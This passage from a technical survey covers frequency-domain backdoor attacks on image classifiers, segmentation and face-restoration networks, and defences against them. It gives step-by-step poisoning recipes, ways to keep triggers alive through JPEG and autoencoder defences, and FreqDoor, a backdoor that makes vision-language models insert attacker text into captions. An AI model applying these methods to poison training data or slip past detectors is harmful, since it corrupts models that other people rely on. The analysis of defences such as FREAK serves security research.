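Li and colleagues claim at least 99% in their abstract, but on CIFAR-10 they reached it only by raising the test-time magnitude to 250. The same calculation as for FTrojan gives a PSNR of about 24 decibels at that magnitude, close to the white square's, and about 38 decibels for the weaker trigger in the training images.

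A patch does worse here because random cropping often removes it. A randomly placed patch reached 33% to 53% success on CIFAR-10, and one fixed in a corner did no better than chance. A wave that covers the whole image survives any crop, but training also turns some copies grey at random, which deletes a trigger made only of colour. Adding strong noise to the training images cut CTRL's success rate to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, a smaller loss than most of the filters above cause.

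CTRL remains a standard test case. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, uses it at a 0.5% poisoning rate. By contrast, *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) found that three other invisible triggers, WaNet's warp, ISSBA's hidden message and a colour filter, fail on contrastive encoders. It attributes this to their similarity to the random alterations that the encoder learns to ignore.

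Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that CTRL and similar poison-only attacks also fall short because the encoder learns to link the trigger with the target class but never learns to ignore the rest of the picture. A panda with the trigger may therefore still look like a panda to the encoder. They place a triggered picture of something unrelated next to a picture of the target class in a single image, so that random crops often pair the two. This improved on earlier poison-only attacks by 1.2% to 45.9% on ImageNet-100. The improvement comes from the layout of the poisoned images and did not require a frequency trigger.

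## Choosing the frequencies a network is most sensitive to

FTrojan puts its trigger at the same two positions in the spectrum regardless of which network the victim trains. Hammoud and Ghanem considered that choice arbitrary. In their attack, the attacker first measures which frequencies disturb the network most and then puts the trigger there.

### The Fourier heatmap

They take the measurement from Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, who wanted to know why networks fail on noisy or foggy pictures. (This is a different Yin from the one behind *3S-Attack*.) For each frequency $(i,j)$, they build a wave $U_{i,j}$, a grid of pixel values whose squares sum to 1. Its DFT is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror-image position, because a wave made of real numbers always occupies such a pair. They then add the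 wave to each test image $X$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $v$ is the strength of the wave and $r$ is a random sign, +1 or −1. The network's error rate on these images becomes the value of cell $(i,j)$, and repeating the test for every frequency fills in the Fourier heatmap. The heatmaps in earlier sections described images, but this one describes a network.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that a normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made a network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the data set, training method and network design. An attacker who wants the victim's heatmap therefore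 seems to need a network much like the victim's.

### Replacing coefficients

Like Gu and colleagues, Hammoud and Ghanem assume that the victim hands training over to the attacker. The victim accepts the finished network if its accuracy on validation images is satisfactory. This is a much stronger assumption than FTrojan's. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a network of the victim's design on clean data and compute its Fourier heatmap.
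2. Select the $k$ frequencies with the highest error rates. A mask $M$ is 1 at these positions and 0 elsewhere.
3. Choose one value for each colour channel and write it into a grid $A$ at the selected positions, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Replace the selected coefficients in some of the training images and change the labels of those images to the target.
5. Train a new network on the mixture of clean and poisoned images.

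For one colour channel $S$ of an image, with $\mathcal F$ for the DFT, the replacement is

$$S'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(S)\odot(1-M)+A\big).$$

Subtracting the original image gives the change in the pixels:

$$S'-S=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M\odot(A-\mathcal F(S))\big).$$

This change depends on $\mathcal F(S)$, the image's own content at the selected frequencies, so it differs from image to image. FTrojan adds to an image's coefficients instead of replacing them, so it changes every image in the same way.

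The steadily brightening row from earlier sections has a DCT coefficient of 0 at $k=4$, and the same row with its fourth pixel raised to 80 has 14.14. Setting this coefficient to 20 moves every pixel by 7.07 levels in the first row but only 2.07 in the second, whereas adding 20 to it would move every pixel by 7.07 in both. Setting it to 20 leaves both rows with the same amount of the $k=4$ pattern, so the network still gets a constant signal to learn.

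The pixel changes vary less from image to image at high frequencies, because most photographs have little content there. $A-\mathcal F(S)$ is then close to $A$, so replacing a coefficient with $A$ is nearly the same as adding $A$ to it. Hammoud and Ghanem describe their trigger as dynamic and support this with magnified difference images, but they don't measure how much the pattern varies.

Replacing coefficients also leaves a trace that adding to them does not. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the attack overwrites 100 of the 1,024 frequencies in each channel, by default with the same value. An ordinary photograph would almost never have 100 identical coefficients. Hammoud and Ghanem argue that inspecting the spectrum may fail because the attacker can choose any values, but a defender can notice repetition without knowing the value in advance. They also tried random values at each position, which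 worked about as well (97.6% attack success at 1% poisoning). This removes the repetition within an image, but the values would still repeat across poisoned images. They did not test the DCT detector of Zeng and colleagues.

### Attack results

The table gives attack success rates for ResNet18.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.54% | 60.57% | 71.12% | – |
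| 0.2% | 72.31% | 92.78% | 89.59% | – |
| 0.5% | – | – | – | 0.17% |
| 1% | 99.44% | 98.99% | 98.62% | 87.74% |
| 2% | – | – | – | 98.01% |
| 3% | 99.79% | 99.93% | 99.80% | 98.32% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. The success rate jumps over a narrow range of poisoning rates. On CIFAR-10, it rose from almost nothing with 50 poisoned images to 72% with 100.

The range also depends on the network. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 87% on DenseNet121 and 0.4% on VGG19. On CIFAR-100, VGG19 needed a poisoning rate of 3%. Hammoud and Ghanem attribute the difference to skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer unchanged. VGG19 has none, so a faint trigger may fade before reaching the output. Their ImageNet results contradict this, since at 0.5% poisoning the success rate was 92% on VGG19 and 0.17% on ResNet18, which has skip connections.

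The trigger is very faint. Its PSNR on ImageNet is 46.2 to 47.6 decibels, depending on the network, which corresponds to a typical change of about one level per pixel. FTrojan scores 44.9 in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, the sensitivity-based trigger scores 43.2 and FTrojan 41.0, and both succeed more than 99% of the time at poisoning rates of 3% to 10%. Measuring the network's sensitivity therefore raises PSNR by about two decibels over FTrojan's fixed positions, a modest improvement for the extra access required. It does not clearly reduce the number of poisoned images needed either, because Wang and colleagues reported high success on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, although with a stronger trigger and different networks.

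### Whether sensitivity is what matters

Hammoud and Ghanem compared the most sensitive frequencies with randomly chosen ones and with the least sensitive ones, using ResNet18 on ImageNet.

| Frequencies | PSNR | Success at 1% poisoning | Success at 2% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.3 | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, first choice | 47.6 | 53.9% | 60.5% |
| Random, second choice | 46.6 | 56.9% | 66.1% |
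| Least sensitive, weak trigger | 51.2 | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| Least sensitive, strong trigger | 31.2 | 0.3% | 92.8% |

The comparison with random frequencies is reasonably fair, because the PSNRs are close. For the least sensitive frequencies, the squared change was either 2.5 times smaller or 40 times larger than for the most sensitive ones, so neither row is a fair comparison. The stronger of these two triggers did worse than the weaker one at 1% poisoning and much better at 2%. This looks like chance variation between single training runs near the point where the backdoor starts to work.

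They conclude that a network already relies on its most sensitive frequencies, so it learns a trigger there easily. A simpler explanation is that the least sensitive frequencies are mostly low ones, where FTrojan's trigger also did badly. If so, most sets of middle and high frequencies would work, and the attacker would not need a heatmap of the victim's network.

One of their experiments supports the simpler explanation. They poisoned ResNet18's CIFAR-10 training data with frequencies and values chosen for other networks. At a 0.4% poisoning rate, the borrowed triggers succeeded 94% to 95% of the time, while ResNet18's own trigger succeeded 85% to 92% of the time, depending on how they set the values. A poison-only attacker could therefore probably train a substitute network and use its heatmap to choose the frequencies.

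Hammoud and Ghanem warn that a borrowed trigger may change the victim's heatmap more. They computed heatmaps of backdoored networks and found that their own attack caused mild changes, an attack with random frequencies produced scattered sensitive spots, and an attack with the least sensitive frequencies greatly increased sensitivity. BadNets patches and blended triggers also changed the heatmap strongly. A defender with a clean network for comparison might notice such changes. FREAK also uses sensitivity to look for poisoned images.

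*BadViM* (2025) applies the idea to Vision Mamba, a newer type of network that reads an image as a sequence of small pieces. The attack measures how much each wave raises the network's loss, rather than its error rate. It then fills the most sensitive frequencies with random noise and transforms the result back into a pixel pattern.

### Compression and autoencoders

The standard defences did poorly against the sensitivity-based trigger. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor, giving an anomaly index below its threshold of 2. The backdoor still worked after pruning had reduced the network's accuracy on clean images. The spectral signatures defence of Tran and colleagues caught between 6% and 45% of the poisoned images in three tests.

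Hammoud and Ghanem therefore proposed two defences that alter the spectrum of incoming images. JPEG compression erases small changes to high-frequency coefficients. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and then reconstructs it, loses fine detail in the process. Each defence reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero.

JPEG compression and the autoencoder both lower clean accuracy considerably. The published table gives a clean accuracy of 0% with the autoencoder and an attack success rate of 83.15% with JPEG, which contradicts the text, so the two entries were probably swapped. With that correction, clean accuracy falls from 94.4% to 86.9% with JPEG and to 83.2% with the autoencoder. A network trained on processed images might lose less accuracy, but in this setting the attacker trains the network.

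The attacker can also prepare for the defence by including compressed or autoencoded copies of the poisoned images in training. The network then learns to respond to what remains of the trigger after processing. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with JPEG copies kept an attack success rate above 80% at compression levels that reduced clean accuracy by ten points. For the autoencoder, Hammoud and Ghanem report only that the backdoor still works on unprocessed images, so it is less certain that this training defeats the autoencoder defence.

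The preparation has drawbacks. With both kinds of copy, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 36% of the time at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 90% of the time at 1%. On traffic signs, a larger network, WideResNet34, lost 5 to 8 percentage points of clean accuracy at a 3% poisoning rate. A victim who knows what accuracy to expect could reject such a network.

### Choosing frequencies that survive filtering

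Poison-only attackers can't prepare a network for filtering in this way, but they can choose frequencies that filters leave intact. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (Yue, Lv and colleagues, 2023) chooses such frequencies without a trained network. Like the clean-label version of FTrojan, it alters only images of the target class.

In one attack, the attacker transforms all the images of the target class with the DCT, filters copies of them, and keeps the 50 frequencies whose coefficients the filter changes least. The trigger sets coefficients to fixed values, so the pixel change varies more between images at frequencies where the images differ widely. To find these, the attacker picks the few frequencies with the largest coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This measure is unreliable for DCT coefficients,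 which can be positive or negative and average close to zero, so a large ratio may only mean that the average is very small. Finally, the attacker raises the fixed values until SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, is just above 0.9.

For CIFAR-10 the method selected (1,10), (1,9) and (0,10). A filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions keeps about 80% of the amplitude at these frequencies, compared with 30% at FTrojan's middle frequency. Yue and colleagues also tested higher and lower positions, adjusting the strength so that each attack still worked.

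| Frequencies | PSNR | Attack success | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (28,0), (30,0), (31,0) | 31.2 | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| (1,10), (1,9), (0,10) | 24.1 | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| (1,7), (3,6), (5,3) | 21.6 | 88.2% | 84.7% |

A trigger that survives filtering has to be much stronger. At 24.1 decibels the typical change is about 16 levels per pixel, close to that of the white square in the FTrojan comparison, so the word "invisible" in the title overstates how hard the trigger is to see. The 95.6% is also uncertain, because the 2022 preprint by Yue and colleagues gives both 95.56% and 91.00% for the same trigger.

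Across three data sets and two network designs, the attack succeeded on 90% to 96% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. It also worked in self-supervised learning. When Yue and colleagues reused an encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images on another set of photographs, 99.7% of triggered images were classified as cars, the class they had poisoned. Traffic signs have no car class, so they had to test the trigger to find out which label it produced.

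The filtering results are hard to interpret because filtering also reduced clean accuracy, from 90.6% to 57.3% with a Gaussian filter and to 76.5% with a median filter. A network that misclassifies many blurred images may classify some of them as cars even without a trigger, and Yue and colleagues don't report how often that happened. They filtered only the test images. A defender who also filtered the training images might keep more accuracy, but most of the trigger would survive in both sets.

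Their test of Neural Cleanse is less reassuring for the attacker than they suggest. Neural Cleanse gave three harmless labels an anomaly index above 2 and the real target 1.80, and they count this as a failure to detect the backdoor. A defender who saw three warnings would probably reject the network anyway, though attempts to repair it would focus on the wrong labels.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that anomaly detection on the spectrum might find their trigger. If poisoned images were a sizeable share of the target class, averaging the spectra of that class's images would reveal three adjacent spikes, much as it would reveal FTrojan's two.

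## FIBA: mixing in the low-frequency amplitudes of another image

FTrojan and the sensitivity-based attack write values chosen by the attacker into the spectrum. FIBA instead mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of a second picture, the trigger image, into those of each image to be poisoned. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) designed *FIBA* for medical imaging, where many networks do more than classify whole images. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as kidney, tumour or background, and a detection network draws boxes around objects. A patch or a warp changes what some pixels show, so their labels may no longer fit. Feng and colleagues therefore wanted a trigger that leaves every structure in its place.

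### Blending the amplitudes

The attacker applies the DFT to the clean image $x$ and the trigger image $x_t$, and separates each coefficient into its amplitude $A$ and phase $P$. Inside a window of low frequencies, the attacker blends the two sets of amplitudes. The new image combines the blended amplitudes with the clean image's phases:

$$A'=M\odot\big[(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t\big]+(1-M)\odot A_x,\qquad x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(A'\odot e^{iP_x}\big).$$

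The mask $M$ is 1 inside the window and 0 outside. The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how much of the trigger image's amplitude is mixed in, and Feng and colleagues used 0.15 or 0.20. The window size $\beta$ sets how far the window extends from zero frequency, as a fraction of the image's height and width. At their usual value of 0.10, the window spans a fifth of each axis and holds about 4% of the coefficients, or roughly 2,000 per channel in a 224 × 224 image.

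Suppose the clean image has the coefficient $300+400i$ at some low frequency, which means an amplitude of 500 and a phase of 53°. The trigger image has $-900+1200i$ there, with an amplitude of 1,500 and a phase of 127°. For $\alpha=0.15$, the new amplitude is

$$0.85\times500+0.15\times1500=650.$$

Multiplying the clean coefficient by 650/500 keeps its phase and gives $390+520i$. The wave becomes 30% stronger and its crests stay where they were. Blending the pixels of the two images with the same weights would instead give $120+520i$, which has an amplitude of 534 and a phase of 77°. The crests would then move by 24°, a fifteenth of a wavelength.

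### Why the phase stays

An edge in an image is a place where waves of many frequencies rise or fall together, and their phases determine where that happens. If you swap the amplitudes of two photographs but keep their phases, each still shows its original scene, with odd contrast and colours. Feng and colleagues' attack, FIBA, keeps the original image's phases, so the outline of a tumour stays in place. It also leaves the high-frequency amplitudes unchanged, so fine detail survives and the poisoned image differs from the original mainly in smooth shading.

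This shading varies between images because it comes from strengthening or weakening each image's own low-frequency waves. The network therefore has to learn a profile of amplitudes, and many photographs have similar profiles. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on skin photographs with one trigger image, other trigger images set off the backdoor 83.05% of the time.

Feng and colleagues fixed this by also training on images that were each mixed with one of 1,000 other photographs but kept their correct labels. The attack success rate fell to 7.21% for other trigger images, and fell by only 0.36 points for the real one. This requires as many extra images as poisoned ones, which doubles the share of altered training images. They consider a hospital that hands its data to an outside company for training, and that company could set these proportions freely.

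### Skin, kidneys and endoscopy

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks and compared it with a white patch, an ordinary blend at 15% and WaNet's warp.

| | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ISIC-2019, 25,331 skin photographs | KiTS-19, CT scans of 210 patients | EAD-2019, 2,147 endoscopy frames |
| Attacker's aim | Any lesion becomes actinic keratosis | Tumour becomes healthy kidney | Image flaw becomes instrument |
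| Poisoning rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Success, FIBA | 99.5% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| Success, blend | 99.9% | 67.6% | 16.3% |
| Success, patch | 99.9% | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Success, warp | 99.4% | 21.7% | 10.6% |

For segmentation, success is measured as the share of tumour pixels that the network labels as kidney. For detection, it is the share of boxes around flaws, such as glare, that the network labels as an instrument.

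On skin photographs every attack worked, and FIBA lowered clean accuracy from 86.15% to 85.43%. The position of the window mattered little there, and a version that blended high instead of low frequencies succeeded 98.4% of the time.

The kidney scans are the best evidence for FIBA. On clean scans, the tumour area the network marked overlapped the true area by 54.5% (the shared area divided by the combined area), and the trigger reduced this to 21.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute FIBA's lead over the other attacks to keeping each pixel's meaning intact, but the ordinary blend changes phases and did nearly as well. Its success rate was only 3.8 points lower, less than the standard deviation of either attack over the three training runs. The warp, which does move structures, did much worse. Even its 21.7% success rate may not be due to a backdoor, since a clean network also mislabels some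 tumour pixels, and Feng and colleagues give no success rate for a clean network.

None of the attacks worked well for detection. Feng and colleagues call FIBA's six-point lead over the patch and the warp a large margin, but FIBA still failed on five boxes out of six. The detector was also poor at finding flaws in clean frames.

A larger blend ratio makes the attack stronger but more visible. On the kidney scans, success rose from 58.8% at $\alpha=0.1$ to 78.2% at 0.4, but odd shadows appeared when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.2. Varying the window size $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.20 had little effect, with success between 99.1% and 99.5% on skin photographs and between 68.6% and 71.4% on kidney scans. In a typical photograph, each doubling of frequency adds about the same total power, so halving a window that covers four or five doublings removes only the highest one.

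### Defence tests

On the skin-lesion networks, FIBA's backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-pruning had removed 80% of the neurons, while the patch trigger's success rate fell below 10% with 40% removed. STRIP did not separate poisoned from clean images, and the Grad-CAM heat maps looked like those of a clean network.

Neural Cleanse gave the FIBA network an anomaly index of 1.26, compared with 0.83 for a clean network and 2.56 for the patch. The blend (1.68) and the warp (1.89) also stayed under the detection threshold of 2. DF-TND looks for an unusual rise in the score of one class. FIBA produced a rise of 6.72, the lowest of the six attacks, compared with 60.44 for the patch.

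All of these defences look at the network's behaviour, and Feng and colleagues did not test a detector that inspects spectra. The next section covers FREAK, a defence that its developers applied to FIBA.

### Why later measurements disagree

Later papers that compare against FIBA report very different amounts of visible change. Hammoud and Ghanem measured a PSNR of 18.05 decibels on ImageNet and 19.40 on CIFAR-10. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, the LFBA paper, reports 29.69 on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 figures correspond to typical changes of about 27 and 8 intensity levels per pixel.

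The formula shows how settings can produce such a gap. Each amplitude in the window changes by $\alpha(A_t-A_x)$, and the size-preserving DFT keeps the sum of squares. Apart from rounding and clipping, the mean squared difference is therefore

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{\alpha^2}{N_1N_2}\sum_{\text{window}}(A_t-A_x)^2,$$

so doubling $\alpha$ costs 6 decibels. To get from 29.69 to 19.40 decibels with the same trigger image, $\alpha$ would have to grow by a factor of 3.3, for example from 0.15 to 0.49.

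*FreqDoor* uses the same blending formula and reports PSNRs of 32.96, 27.75, 24.09 and 21.44 decibels at blend ratios $\alpha$ of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The squared change implied by these values fits a term in $\alpha^2$ plus a small constant, to within 0.3 decibels. The constant probably comes from frequencies outside the window. The printed formula leaves these unchanged, but the description of the test mentions a fixed mixing ratio for them.

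The choice of trigger image can matter just as much. The window always includes zero frequency, which holds the average brightness. If the trigger image is on average 80 levels brighter than the clean image, a ratio of 0.15 raises every pixel by 12 levels, and this alone limits the PSNR to 26.5 decibels. With a difference of 20 levels, the limit is 38.6 decibels. Differences in the blend ratio or the trigger image are therefore the most likely explanation for the conflicting figures.

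The LFBA paper's weaker trigger also worked less well on CIFAR-10. With 5% of the training set poisoned, its attack success rate was 68.83%, against 95.06% for Hammoud and Ghanem, though on different networks. Trigger strength is only part of the explanation, because the LFBA paper got 98.88% on traffic signs, 99.16% on faces and 92.14% on Tiny ImageNet at nearly the same PSNR. FIBA also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points, much as FTrojan did at low positions, possibly for the same reason.

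### A colour shift without a high-frequency trace

The LFBA paper also compared average DCT heatmaps of 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned images. FTrojan left two spikes, while FIBA left what the paper calls a noticeable colour shift. FIBA changes a whole block of coefficients, so if the trigger image has more contrast than the average clean image, the entire low-frequency corner of the heatmap changes colour.

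The heatmap's colours can also change where the coefficients have not. Plotting programs often stretch the colour scale from the smallest value to the largest, and the largest values lie in the low-frequency corner. If the scale starts at 0 and its maximum rises from 10 to 13, a cell with the value 5 moves from halfway up the scale to 38% of the way up. The heatmap can therefore look different all over even though FIBA adds almost nothing at high frequencies.

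The images can also change colour, because the attacker blends the average of each colour channel separately. If a clean image has average red, green and blue values of 130, 120 and 110, and a sunset has 200, 120 and 60, blending them at $\alpha=0.15$ gives averages of 140.5, 120 and 102.5. Every pixel shifts slightly towards orange, while the brightness $Y$ rises by only 2.3 levels. In the DCT spectrum, this tint changes only the top left coefficient of each channel.

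A defender who averaged the images under each label to look for the tint would have trouble interpreting the result. Unlike FTrojan's spikes, differences in average colour also occur naturally. Pictures of ships, for example, contain more blue than pictures of frogs.

### AS-FIBA: a learned mixture for face restoration

Later attacks also borrow amplitudes or frequency content from a second image. DUBA, discussed in a later section, swaps amplitudes. *AS-FIBA* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attacks face restoration networks, which turn blurred or noisy portraits into sharp ones. These networks have no class label to change, so the attack trains them to return a blurred picture, made by shrinking the input to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again. A user who gets a blurred portrait may assume that the photograph was too damaged to restore.

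Song and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that receives both the portrait and the trigger image. It splits the features of each into low- and high-frequency parts and sets, for each portrait, how much of the trigger image's features to add to each part. They trained it with a second network that had to recover the trigger image from the difference between the original and the altered portrait, which forces the change to carry information about the trigger. A limit on the size of the change keeps it faint. The training doesn't involve the victim's network, so the same trained network can be used against many victims.

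AS-FIBA's poisoned images are much closer to the originals than FIBA's. The mean squared distance between clean and poisoned images at low frequencies was 35.5 for AS-FIBA and 312.2 for FIBA. At high frequencies it was 0.59 and 0.55, respectively. The generator could change either band, but almost all of its change was in the low one. If the distances are in ordinary pixel units, they correspond to a PSNR of about 32.6 decibels for AS-FIBA and 23.2 for FIBA.

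Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output looked more like the blurred target than like a proper restoration. They report average success rates of 81.7% for AS-FIBA and 77.9% for FIBA across six restoration networks and three photo collections.

The difference probably comes from a misprint. AS-FIBA's success rate against GPEN, one of the six networks, is given as 56.00% on a collection of children's portraits, although GPEN resisted nearly all the attacks. The correct figure is probably 0.56%, or one portrait in 180, because every other success rate on that collection is a multiple of 1/180 after rounding and 56.00% is not. GPEN's outputs also had almost the same quality score with the trigger (4.28) as without it (4.32). With that correction, AS-FIBA's average is 78.6%, level with FIBA's. AS-FIBA did more damage to normal restoration, mainly on a network called CodeFormer,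 where only about 80% of clean portraits were still restored properly.

### FreqDoor: captions with an inserted message

FreqDoor, from September 2026, applies FIBA's formula to vision-language models, which produce text from a picture and a written prompt. Given a triggered picture and an unchanged prompt, the model writes a normal caption or answer with the attacker's text inserted.

The attacker needs full access to the model but retrains only its projector, the small component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. The attacker poisons 40% of the training examples. Training adds a term to the usual next-word prediction loss that keeps the predicted words close in meaning to the correct ones, so that the rest of the caption still describes the picture.

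| Attack success rate | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Captions, COCO | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

A BadNets patch did as well or better on BLIP-2, with 99.2% on COCO, so the argument for FreqDoor is that its trigger is harder to notice. At the default blend ratio of 0.15, the PSNR is about 27.7 decibels, a typical change of 10 levels per pixel. That is a large change for a trigger its makers call imperceptible, although smooth shading is less conspicuous than a patch.

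The trigger partly survived image processing. On Flickr8k, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate to 53–64%, depending on the model. After blurring, the rate was 75.9% on InstructBLIP but only 8.5% on LLaVA. The LLaVA result is surprising because blurring mostly spares low frequencies, and in a separate test LLaVA responded almost exclusively to the low-frequency part of the trigger. The blurred images may have differed too much from the training images for the backdoor to work.

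Detection results also varied by model. The feature-based spectral signatures defence was close to chance on all three, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.58. Beatrix, which detects unusual correlations between a network's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.990 on BLIP-2, 0.810 on InstructBLIP and 0.578 on LLaVA. The BLIP-2 figure can't be quite right, because Beatrix detected only 57.6% of poisoned images there at a 5% false-positive rate, which limits the AUROC to 0.979. Beatrix still separates most poisoned images from clean ones on BLIP-2, the model on which FreqDoor worked most reliably.

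## FREAK: detecting poisoned images by the frequencies the network relies on

FREAK examines both the image and the network, whereas the DCT detector examines only the image and defences such as Neural Cleanse examine only the network. For each incoming image, FREAK computes which frequencies the network relies on for its prediction, and it flags the image if they differ from the usual ones. Hammoud and Ghanem, who had built the sensitivity-based attack, developed FREAK with Adel Bibi and Philip Torr and described it in *Don't FREAK Out*. They reasoned that a network with a frequency trigger must rely on the trigger's frequencies to output the attacker's label.

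### A frequency map for each image

FREAK computes how much the network's score for the winning class would change if each Fourier amplitude of an image $x$ grew slightly:

$$\nabla_{\text{FREAK}}(x)=\frac{\partial f^{c}(x)}{\partial|\mathcal F(x)|},\qquad c=\arg\max_j f^{j}(x).$$

Here $f^j$ is the score for class $j$, so the defender doesn't need the image's true label. The chain rule shows what the gradient measures. If $P$ is the phase of the image at some frequency, and $G$ is the size-preserving DFT of the ordinary pixel gradient, with phase $Q$, then with the phases held fixed

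$$\frac{\partial f^{c}}{\partial|\mathcal F(x)|}=|G|\cos(P-Q).$$

The value is large when the network responds strongly to waves of that frequency and the crests of the image's wave fall where they produce that response. The formula leaves out the amplitude of the image's wave, so a faint trigger can produce a large value if the network has learned to respond to it.

One backward pass through the network gives the values for all frequencies. FREAK computes a separate map for each image, whereas the Fourier heatmap used in the sensitivity-based attack describes the whole network.

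FREAK then takes these steps:

1. Mark the $k$ frequencies with the largest values as 1 and all others as 0. The default $k$ is 5,000, about a tenth of the 50,176 frequencies in one channel of a photograph 224 pixels wide.
2. Count the marked frequencies in each 12×12 square of the map (sum pooling).
3. Average the maps of 32 clean images to get a reference.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between this reference and the map of each of 128 other clean images.
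5. Fit a normal distribution to the 128 distances.
6. Flag a new image if its distance is too unlikely under this distribution.

The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a row of four squares holds 4, 3, 2 and 1 marked frequencies. Turning it into 3, 4, 2, 1 takes one move of one mark by one square. Turning it into 1, 2, 3, 4 takes ten such moves, an average of one square per mark. The distance depends on both how many marks move and how far they move.

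For step 6, FREAK computes the log-likelihood of a distance $d$, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clean distances:

$$\ell(d)=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

It flags the image if $\ell$ lies more than $\alpha$ standard deviations from its average over the 128 clean images. If the clean distances follow a bell curve, this simplifies to flagging images with

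$$\frac{|d-\mu|}{\sigma}>\sqrt{1+\sqrt2\,\alpha}.$$

At the default $\alpha=1$, the threshold is 1.55 standard deviations, which would flag 12% of clean images if their distances were normally distributed. The reported false-positive rates are much lower, so the distances probably aren't normally distributed. A few extreme clean images among the 128 would widen the estimated spread and loosen the threshold.

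To use FREAK, a defender needs the trained network, access to its gradients and 160 clean images, but no poisoned images or assumptions about the trigger. A customer who can only send images to the network and read the labels it returns cannot use FREAK.

### Results on ImageNet

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues tested FREAK on ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
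|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FTrojan | 100% | 1.39% |
| FIBA | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets patch | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG stripes | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet warp | 2.34% | 1.95% |

On the larger ResNet34, also used for the FTrojan figures quoted earlier, FREAK flagged 99.61% of images with the sensitivity-based trigger and 91.20% of those with FIBA's, at false-positive rates of 1.95% and 7.31%. As with the DCT detector, false alarms matter most when triggers are rare. If 1% of the images submitted to the ResNet18 networks carried a trigger, 42% of the flagged images would be poisoned if the trigger were FTrojan's, and 15% if it were FIBA's.

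The false-positive rate may also be higher for clean images of the target class. FREAK differentiates the target label's score for poisoned images but another label's score for most clean ones, which could explain part of the difference between their maps. If so, clean images of the target class would have maps more like those of poisoned images, but they are too small a part of the test to affect the average false-positive rate much.

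FREAK's success with the BadNets patch is understandable. If the network recognises the patch, the network's gradient with respect to the pixels should be concentrated in one small area and therefore spread over many frequencies, like the patch itself.

### Why FIBA is harder to detect

FIBA changed the images far more than the other two frequency triggers, yet FREAK missed about 10% of FIBA's poisoned images and almost none of the others. FIBA's PSNR was 24.0 decibels, a typical change of 16 levels per pixel. FTrojan's was 44.9 decibels, and the sensitivity-based trigger's was 49.5, a typical change of less than one level.

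Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues attribute this to FIBA's use of low frequencies, which a clean network also relies on. The binary map makes the problem worse because it records which frequencies the network is sensitive to, but not how sensitive it is to each. If a low frequency is already among the 5,000 marked, the backdoor can double the network's sensitivity to it without changing the map.

Raising $\alpha$ reduces false alarms at little cost for the other two triggers but at a high cost for FIBA:

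| $\alpha$ | Sensitivity-based | FTrojan | FIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% / 1.56% | 100% / 1.39% | 90.15% / 5.31% |
| 2 | 99.02% / 0.78% | 100% / 1.17% | 81.49% / 2.96% |
| 4 | 96.09% / 0.39% | 100% / 1.17% | 65.00% / 1.25% |

Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

### Blends and warps

FREAK did about as well as chance on WaNet, flagging poisoned and clean images about equally often. It did a little better than chance on blended images, flagging them 2.3 times as often as clean ones, but it missed nine in ten of them.

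Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues don't explain these two results, beyond noting that they tested only a fraction of the attacks made in pixel space. A likely reason for the blend result is that the trigger is an ordinary picture, so the network can recognise it with the same frequencies it uses for other pictures. A warp shifts edges slightly, and the network may detect the shift with the frequencies it uses for edges.

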